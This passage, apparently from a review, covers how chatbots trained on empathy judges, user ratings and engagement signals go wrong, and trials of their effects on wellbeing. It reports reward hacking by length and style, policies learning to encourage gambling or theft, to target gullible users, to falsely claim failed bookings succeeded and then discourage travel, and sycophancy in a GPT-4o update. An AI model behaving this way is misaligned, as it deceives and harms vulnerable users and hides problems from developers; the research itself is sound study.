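For the empathy reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasonably good judge when given a long prompt that the researchers had designed with psychologists. But each verdict required thousands of tokens, too many for a training run with thousands of verdicts, and Gemini performed much worse when they shortened the prompt. They therefore trained their own models on preference data. To produce the data, Gemini inferred what each user wanted, wrote five replies of different quality and improved the weaker ones. The original annotators of the conversations checked Gemini's analyses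 and graded replies. The final dataset pairs excellent replies with worse ones.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on these pairs. The first, WorldPM-72B, is a reward model with 72 billion parameters that gives each reply a single score. The second, with 32 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning and then chooses the better of two replies.

On test pairs from the same source as the training data, WorldPM chose correctly 98.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 93.3%. On pairs with replies from a different language model, the figures were 78.3% and 69.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reasoning judge, which had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. Random guessing would pass that test 25% of the time, against 50% for a single choice. Still, a developer who had only these results would have picked WorldPM.

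WorldPM failed almost immediately as a reward. Within a few steps, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length, regardless of their content. This happened with both GRPO and DAPO, a related update method. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to their preference data, in which the preferred reply was usually the longer one.

The test could not reveal this preference for longer replies because the better replies in the test pairs also tended to be longer. If the better reply is longer in nine pairs out of ten, a program that only counts words scores 90%. When the researchers checked by hand, longer replies often were better, so length was a fair clue to quality as long as nobody was optimising for it. But a policy in training can make its replies longer without improving them, and length then no longer indicates quality.

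With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and replies did not suddenly lengthen. The researchers conclude that this judge is more robust, and it evidently was against runaway length. But a smooth curve rules out only a sudden exploit. If the policy had slowly become more flattering, and the judge rewarded flattery, the reward would also have risen smoothly. The judge's score of 69.0% on another model's replies is concerning because training moves the policy's replies away from those the judge learned from. Gemini, with its long prompt, scored 92.0% on the same pairs.

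The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because other features of the stable run could have helped. The reasoning judge compared each reply with a reference answer and gave a reward of 0 or 1, and the run also included the human-likeness judge.

### Changes that delayed the hacking

The researchers tested the reference answer and the 0-or-1 reward separately, using WorldPM. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the policy's reply. In another, it was the estimated probability that the reply was better than the reference answer, a fixed, high-quality reply to the same message. Hacking began after about 3,000 training samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the reference answer.

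A raw score can keep rising as a reply gets longer, but Echo-N1's reward is a probability and is capped at 1. Because the reply is compared with a good answer, the policy also has to meet a reasonable standard to earn much reward. EmpRL's policy earns the most reward for matching the human reply's level of empathy, so showing more empathy than that lowers its reward. Echo-N1's policy instead has to beat the reference answer, and it can do so with any feature that the reward model overrates, including length.

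Converting the probability into a reward of 1 or 0 also delayed the hacking. For example, three sentences of padding might raise a reply's probability of beating the reference from 0.6 to 0.9. This adds 0.3 to the reward if the reward is the probability itself, but nothing if every reply above 0.5 gets a reward of 1. Padding that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 still changes the reward from 0 to 1, so the policy still has a reason to write more, though less often.

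Neither change removed the flaw in WorldPM. Delaying hacking from 3,000 to 4,000 samples mainly helps developers who are watching for it and can stop in time, because the reward keeps rising during hacking and so doesn't reveal it.

The third ablation appears to concern the training of the reasoning judge, which also used reinforcement learning. The judge received a reward only when it chose the right reply, and this reward was multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for the quality of its reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning factor, the reward soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy on held-out examples then declined. Manual inspection showed that the judge was exploiting features of style.

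A judge choosing between two replies can reason badly and still be right half the time by chance. If training rewards only the choice, it also reinforces the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses. A learned judge can therefore pick up shortcuts in its own training before anyone uses it to train a chatbot, as did the simulator in the previous section, which learned to sound more human than people.

### What the empathy judge was told to prefer

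Even if a judge had none of these technical faults and followed its instructions perfectly, a policy trained on it would still learn whatever the instructions favour. One of the three principles in NatureSelect's prompt for judging empathy is to avoid "excessive guidance or overly rational responses", especially when the user needs emotional companionship. The chatbot should help the user release stress rather than push them towards self-improvement. The prompt also requires sincerity and instructs the judge to work out what each user needs, so it does not require the chatbot to praise the user. But a judge that follows it will often score comfort higher than a useful question.

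In one published verdict, a student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam writes that all the memorising is causing a breakdown. The first reply says this must be overwhelming and asks whether the student is still memorising now. In the second, the AI exclaims that the very thought gives it a headache, calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The trained judge gives the first reply 3 points out of 5 and the second 5, a mark the instructions describe as "almost impossible to achieve".

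In its reasoning, the judge marks the question down for bringing the student back to the task and credits the word "torture" with matching the student's emotional intensity. Many students would probably like the second reply better, and this one may need a break with some music. But the exam is still coming, and the first reply at least asks what is happening. By the judge's reasoning, outrage at her manager would serve the woman with the resignation letter better than a question about whether the criticism was fair.

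The judge's preference for replies that take the user's side is harder to detect than WorldPM's bias toward long replies. A word count reveals the length bias, and replies at the maximum length are obviously wrong. A policy that always takes the user's side still writes fluent, plausible messages, and the judge's verdicts are consistent with the instructions the judge was given.

### The company's tests of the finished model

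Echo-N1 improved considerably on most of the company's own tests. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared single replies to emotional messages at the end of 15-round conversations. It preferred Echo-N1 to the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons, to Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial role-play model, in 95.5%, and to Kimi K2, a stronger general model, in 38.0%.

These win rates are not quite consistent with each other. The original Qwen3-32B won 64.8% of comparisons against the fine-tuned version that Echo-N1's reinforcement learning started from. If the results reflected a single scale of quality, multiplying the odds gives Echo-N1 an expected win rate of about 88% against the fine-tuned version, but it won only 65.9%. Gemini may have judged different pairs on different features, such as style in one and content in another.

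The model's score on the company's test of memory, consistency and common sense in conversation fell from 45.5 to 29.1 after fine-tuning and recovered only to 34.5 after reinforcement learning. Neither reward directly measured whether the model remembered what someone had said ten messages ago, which is part of supporting them.

The most elaborate test used 30 simulated conversations in which the simulated user was separate from both the model directing the scene and the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the judge, and it scored progress on three coordinates, much like those in MICA, for understanding, emotional resonance and encouragement to act. The original model failed in all 30 conversations, while Echo-N1 succeeded in 14. The overall score rose from 14.8 for the original model to 72.6 for Echo-N1, compared with 90.7 for Gemini itself.

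Echo-N1 scored 94.5 for outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had joined the top group. That score is the average of three measures. Echo-N1 scored 69.8 and 68.1 on two of them, well below Gemini's 92.6 and 90.1, but its 145.6 on the third was the highest of any model. The third measure is a running total of points over the conversation, with no upper limit. Echo-N1 often took more turns than the leading models to reach a result, which gave it more chances to add points, so some of its apparent success may reflect slowness. The researchers did not train on this measure, but a policy trained on it could learn to prolong conversations.

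In the same test, Echo-N1's conversations mostly made progress on understanding but stayed on the negative side for emotional resonance. The researchers describe a model that analyses the problem and neglects the user's immediate feelings. This is surprising for a model trained on an empathy reward, and it is evidence against the idea that Echo-N1 simply learned to comfort people at the expense of everything else. The reason may be that training covered only single replies to prepared conversations, or that the judges used in training and testing assessed empathy differently.

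Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much of the preference data and supplied the reference replies that Echo-N1 was trained to beat, choosing ones it had rated 3 out of 5. It also judged both emotional-support tests and ranked first in the second. Training could therefore have taught Echo-N1 to write replies that Gemini rates highly, which tests with the same judge would count as empathy. A panel of four models, including Gemini, provides a partly independent check. It gave the original model 52.0 points out of 100 and Echo-N1 75.0. This 23-point gain is clear but much smaller than the 58-point gain on Gemini's measure, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

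The work is a company's preprint about its own model, and the conversations in its main tests are private. People wrote many of the training conversations and checked some of the data. The paper's conclusion mentions "high-resolution human evaluation" as part of the test suite, but all the results it reports for the finished model come from language models or automated benchmarks. Nobody who was lonely or distressed rated Echo-N1's replies, so the experiments are much better evidence of how learned judges fail than of whether the final reward succeeded.

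## Training on users' approval and engagement

A real user's thumbs-up removes the guesswork that weakened the tests of Echo-N1, and the developer gets it for free. It still doesn't show how the user is doing weeks later, and it brings a new problem, because the chatbot can influence the person who rates it. A classifier applies the same standard throughout a conversation, but a person's beliefs and mood change as she reads, so the chatbot can earn her approval either by helping her or by convincing her that it has helped.

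She also can't rate what she doesn't see, such as a risk that the chatbot left out. Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the policy they rate, so it can learn only what gets high ratings from annotators in general. But a user describes herself in the chat, and the app may store notes about her from earlier chats, so the policy can learn what gets high ratings from people like her.

### Manipulation for a thumbs-up

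*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such ratings leads to manipulation. The study used simulated users because repeatedly releasing a worsening model to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 openings for short conversations in four settings.

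| Setting | Simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants encouragement | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
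| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A second language model, in most settings Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

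The starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction is thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her how to hide it. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

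The researchers built the incentive into the simulation. In the advice setting, simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The booking tool failed every time. The experiments therefore show what training does when ratings reward harm, but not how often real ratings do so. The result was still not guaranteed, because KTO can reinforce only replies that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely encourages theft.

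Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but a developer checking this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found stated concern for the user.

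### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

The researchers divided the therapy users into two groups because many people who ask for help with a gambling problem would dislike being told to gamble. Vulnerable users, whose stored notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. The other users, whose notes described them as independent, preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everyone else.

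Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 3, while vulnerable users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9.

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average rating. Its average gain over sound advice is only 0.10, but the difference available to training is larger because each vulnerable user's rating rises by 5 points. The selection step may also make targeting easier to learn, since it keeps only an eighth of the conversations. If vulnerable users' ratings all lie at the extremes, these 2% of users supply up to 16% of the training examples.

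To the developer, the change looks like a slight improvement in satisfaction. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the policy encourages harm in 90% of its conversations with them, that is 1.8% of all conversations. Someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity may miss the behaviour completely, because their prompts don't contain the cues that trigger it. In the experiments, scores on such tests often barely moved even when every training user was vulnerable. When 2% were vulnerable, the scores matched the starting model's.

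The policy learned to target gullible users without any label identifying them. In one follow-up, the only cue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to target the red group even faster. In another, half of the users were vulnerable and both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Withholding personal details therefore made the targeting less precise but didn't stop it, and some of the harm fell on users who didn't like the replies.

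### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

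They then had GPT-4o-mini read the highly rated conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to steer people away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This tactic was subtler than the false claims and still avoided bad ratings.

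In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the policy still learned from the remaining borderline conversations to encourage harmful behaviour. If a judge allows replies that are slightly too encouraging, and users prefer the most encouraging of those, each round makes the policy a little more encouraging. So a judge can be accurate about individual replies and still be too weak a filter.

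Because the users were simulated, these results don't show how real people would rate such replies. The researchers argue that a small minority who reward harmful advice would be enough, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the size of that minority. They cite a user study from the same year in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link but doesn't show that the training was responsible. Manipulation over longer conversations remains largely untested, because training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

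### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Later evidence from real users comes mainly from companies, which have not tested whether their models treat vulnerable people differently. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

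The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The combined model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

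The trial with users was a poor check on this change because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should get good ratings from users even if it has become worse for them. The testers were closer to a held-out evaluator, one whose judgements are not used in training.

OpenAI is confident about what the model did and how it came to release it, but tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have contributed together. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The account describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the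 model without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The blog post *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a reply from Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. He understood the account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same episode, describes these ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. Only the way the ratings entered the reward may have been new.

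OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early test phase and to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

### Different reactions teach different habits

Developers can reward user reactions other than a thumbs-up. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) compared several reactions, using 3.1 million replies from the chatbot BlenderBot to members of the public. For each reaction, they trained a classifier to predict from a reply how the user would respond. They then used best-of-n to send whichever of 20 candidate replies the classifier scored highest, without training the chatbot further.

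Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. GPT-3.5 labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Signal | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
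| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that keep the user talking made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly, and people liked its replies no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. Choosing replies that lead to a joyful answer halved the share of controversial ones. The percentages would all fit a sample of 200 replies. In that case, unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance, while controversial replies fell from 34 to 17, which is less likely to be chance.

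Joy looks like the better signal for casual chat, but it could be the worse one for emotional support. The researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious matters, such as injustice or an unfortunate event in someone's day. A woman who has just been humiliated at work is unlikely to answer a good question with joy. A policy rewarded for users' joyful answers would learn to change the subject or cheer her up.

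*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from its assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

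| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise means only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, including to users who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, because the goodbyes were not repetitive. But the share of replies with a goodbye had nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as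 many follow-up questions as the original.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where asking fewer questions could do the most harm. In one comparison, a user tells the assistant they are having a bad day. The original reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the reward model preferred ends by reassuring the user that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. The list could be valuable to someone in danger, but for someone who wanted to talk, the reply politely closes the conversation.

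Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried those versions on users. But none of the ten had been optimised for hearts, so none had been rewarded for saying goodbye too often. As with simulated users, ranking existing models is easier for a scorer than guiding the training of a new one. The reward model still predicted the direction of change correctly after the training, since real users did give more hearts. However, the extra goodbyes earned hearts without making the conversations better.

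### Engagement as the goal

Some companies openly treat engagement as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared successive versions in seven-day trials with randomly chosen users. It measured the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (the amount of use among those who used them at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

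The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also built models to predict what users would do, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after a long final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave it at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictions also favoured flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the problem in GPT-4o. Meta still used two of the predictions, for continuing and for thumbs-up, to help choose which replies to train on. This exploits the predictions' errors less than a direct reward would, but doesn't remove them.

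The twelfth version showed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured in the laboratory. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In the trial, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The company decided to keep the win rate on real users' conversations below 65%, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

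That limit keeps errors in the reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't address differences between engagement and wellbeing, which the trials did not measure. Breadth and depth rise in the same way whether people enjoy the chats or have nobody else to talk to.

The company's measures of tone are equally hard to interpret. Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The drop in preachy replies may be a real improvement, since few people want a lecture from a chatbot. But a question about whether the manager's criticism was fair could also count as preachy, and the figures don't show how many useful objections were lost too.

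A longer-term signal would avoid some of these errors. Han and colleagues suggest training on trust or on retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. They had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. Training on retention would not reward a premature goodbye that drove people away, but it would strongly reward replies that keep someone needing the same reassurance every night.

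## Whether replies that please people improve their wellbeing

Developers who train chatbots on thumbs-ups, retention or a simulated user's mood assume that replies people like are usually good for them. To test this, researchers have to randomly assign people to a more pleasing or a less pleasing chatbot, then measure how much they like it and how they are doing weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this design.

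### A month with a warmer chatbot

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults who were representative of the UK census. Participants talked to a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version that acted more or less like a friend. At the friendly end, the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other end, it was cold and formal.

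The researchers set the level with a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. They used five settings from −1 to +1, with the unmodified model at 0. Steering gave finer control than a written instruction, and participants could not easily undo it through conversation.

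The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (any setting above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (any setting below 0). The first seven rows are in points out of 100 and the last two in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
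| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The measure of emotional health combined the WHO-5 with a short questionnaire on depression and anxiety. The measure of social health combined loneliness and contact with family and friends. The friendlier models were more pleasant to talk to and left people in a slightly better mood, but a month of conversations with them did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

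The result for emotional health is also precise. Any average benefit was probably smaller than 0.05 SD, which would be one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points. Caution is still needed because the friendlier models were only 5 to 7 points more appealing, and a difference that small might bring a benefit too small to detect. Many participants also presumably had no distress to relieve, since they were drawn from the general population.

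### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues draw on research on motivation and addiction to distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want an experience more while enjoying it less.

In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. Conversations about emotional matters also began with an advantage over those about British policy, the other assigned topic, but had lost most of it by the end of the month.

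Attachment developed differently. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking models, while the feeling of being understood declined. When the study ended, 44% of participants said goodbye to their AI. The odds of doing so were twice those in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once.

These results fit the idea that how much participants wanted to use the AI no longer matched how much they liked using it. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sad when any pleasant routine ends, so this late rise is weaker evidence of dependence than a steady one would have been.

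The researchers also grouped participants by how their ratings changed. For 45%, liking for the AI and attachment to it both rose, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% came to like the AI more without growing more attached. The remaining 23% grew more attached while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models, with about one extra case per 23 people, and combining such a model with emotional conversations added about one case per 11 people. The classification is based on trends in a month of ratings, so it is not a diagnosis, and the trial does not show that people in this group were worse off.

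People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. The emotional group did not differ from people who had only one conversation, while the political group was better off than them. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest an opportunity cost rather than direct harm, although participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

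The most useful finding for training may be that ratings peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around +0.5, and fell at +1. Training a policy on real users' ratings would therefore do little to make it ever more effusive, which is some protection against the runaway praise in Echo-N1's hacked outputs. But attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at about +0.5, and the researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28. Developers also tend to collect ratings after a single interaction, when the friendly models had their largest advantage.

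Giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats barely changed how much people liked it. Without this access, participants still found a relationship-seeking model more personalised than a reserved one. A model may therefore seem to know someone even when it has no access to their earlier chats.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also followed people for four weeks, in a trial by MIT and OpenAI reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes as loneliness, socialising with other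 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were already lonely or having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without it. Participants received $100 for completing the study, which may have kept some people talking who would otherwise have stopped.

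Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined how the same participants' preferences changed. Before and after the four weeks, participants had stated whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations had been personal.

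In both trials, people's stated preferences changed without a matching change in their wellbeing. The change in preference doesn't show that people saw friends less often, and the ChatGPT trial found no significant effect of the assigned topic on socialising. If the change does reduce contact with other people, it may take longer than a month.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Neither trial varied whether the chatbot agreed with people, the habit that emotion scores seem most likely to reward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied this in three experiments on conflicts between people.

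In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

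Afterwards they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made to these ratings.

| Conflict | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
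| Imagined, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. In an earlier preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live chat rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. If developers had trained a model on any of these ratings, it would have become more like the version that left people surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile.

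The live experiment had no neutral version of the model. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". The difference in people's confidence could therefore arise because flattery raised it, because criticism lowered it, or both. The sycophantic version is still relevant to real use because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. In Reddit conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster, those models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

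The preference for flattery was also modest. The flattering version scored 0.46 points, or 9%, higher for quality, which implies that the critical version scored about 5 out of 7 even though it was instructed to find fault with the user. People evidently don't need a chatbot to agree with them to value what it writes. But training can exploit even small differences, especially with GRPO.

In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider their point of view. This is a plausible reason why participants were less willing to apologise, and it fits what counsellors complained about in Yang and colleagues' study, that support systems reinforced one-sided views. Participants' judgements of themselves depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, while a friendly style made no significant difference.

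The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, not whether anyone later apologised, whether a friendship recovered, or how participants felt a month later. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so it is unknown who was at fault, and some people who came away feeling more in the right may have been right.

### Warmth and accuracy

Tone alone did little in these experiments, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that keeping a warm tone while removing the flattery is harder than developers might hope. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they trained language models on replies rewritten to be warmer and tested whether the models remained accurate.

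The instructions for rewriting were to show empathy specific to the user's situation, use caring language, reassure the user, validate their feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping all factual details the same and any additions short. The trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. They agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the original models did, particularly when the user sounded sad.

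The rewritten replies were supposed to preserve the facts, so the models probably did not copy the errors from them. One possible explanation is that warm messages in ordinary writing seldom contradict the recipient, so a model that learns to write more warmly also learns to disagree less.

Nobody in this research optimised a reward, so it is not a case of reward hacking. But it suggests a side effect of training on emotion scores, because RLVER's policy also learned to write much more praise and empathy. RLVER's scores in mathematics and instruction following barely fell, but those tests don't include upset users with mistaken beliefs. A better test would include a man who is frightened by his medication's side effects and believes the tablets are poisoning him. He may well prefer the reply that agrees with him, and neither a mood score nor an empathy identifier would penalise that reply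 for being false.

### Chatbots that made people feel better

Other trials found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They were less lonely after each daily session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely after the session than a control group. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help, which is evidence against their having felt better only because they expected to.

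The clearest of these benefits appeared straight after a conversation, so they are more like the improved mood in Kirk and colleagues' trial than a change in someone's life. The analysis also included only people who completed all seven days. If those who found the chatbot useless were more likely to drop out, it would look more effective than it was.

The Therabot trial (Heinz et al., 2025) measured symptoms over a longer period. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is a language model trained on therapy conversations written by experts. Staff monitored its messages during the trial. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who had access to Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. They also rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with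 a human therapist.

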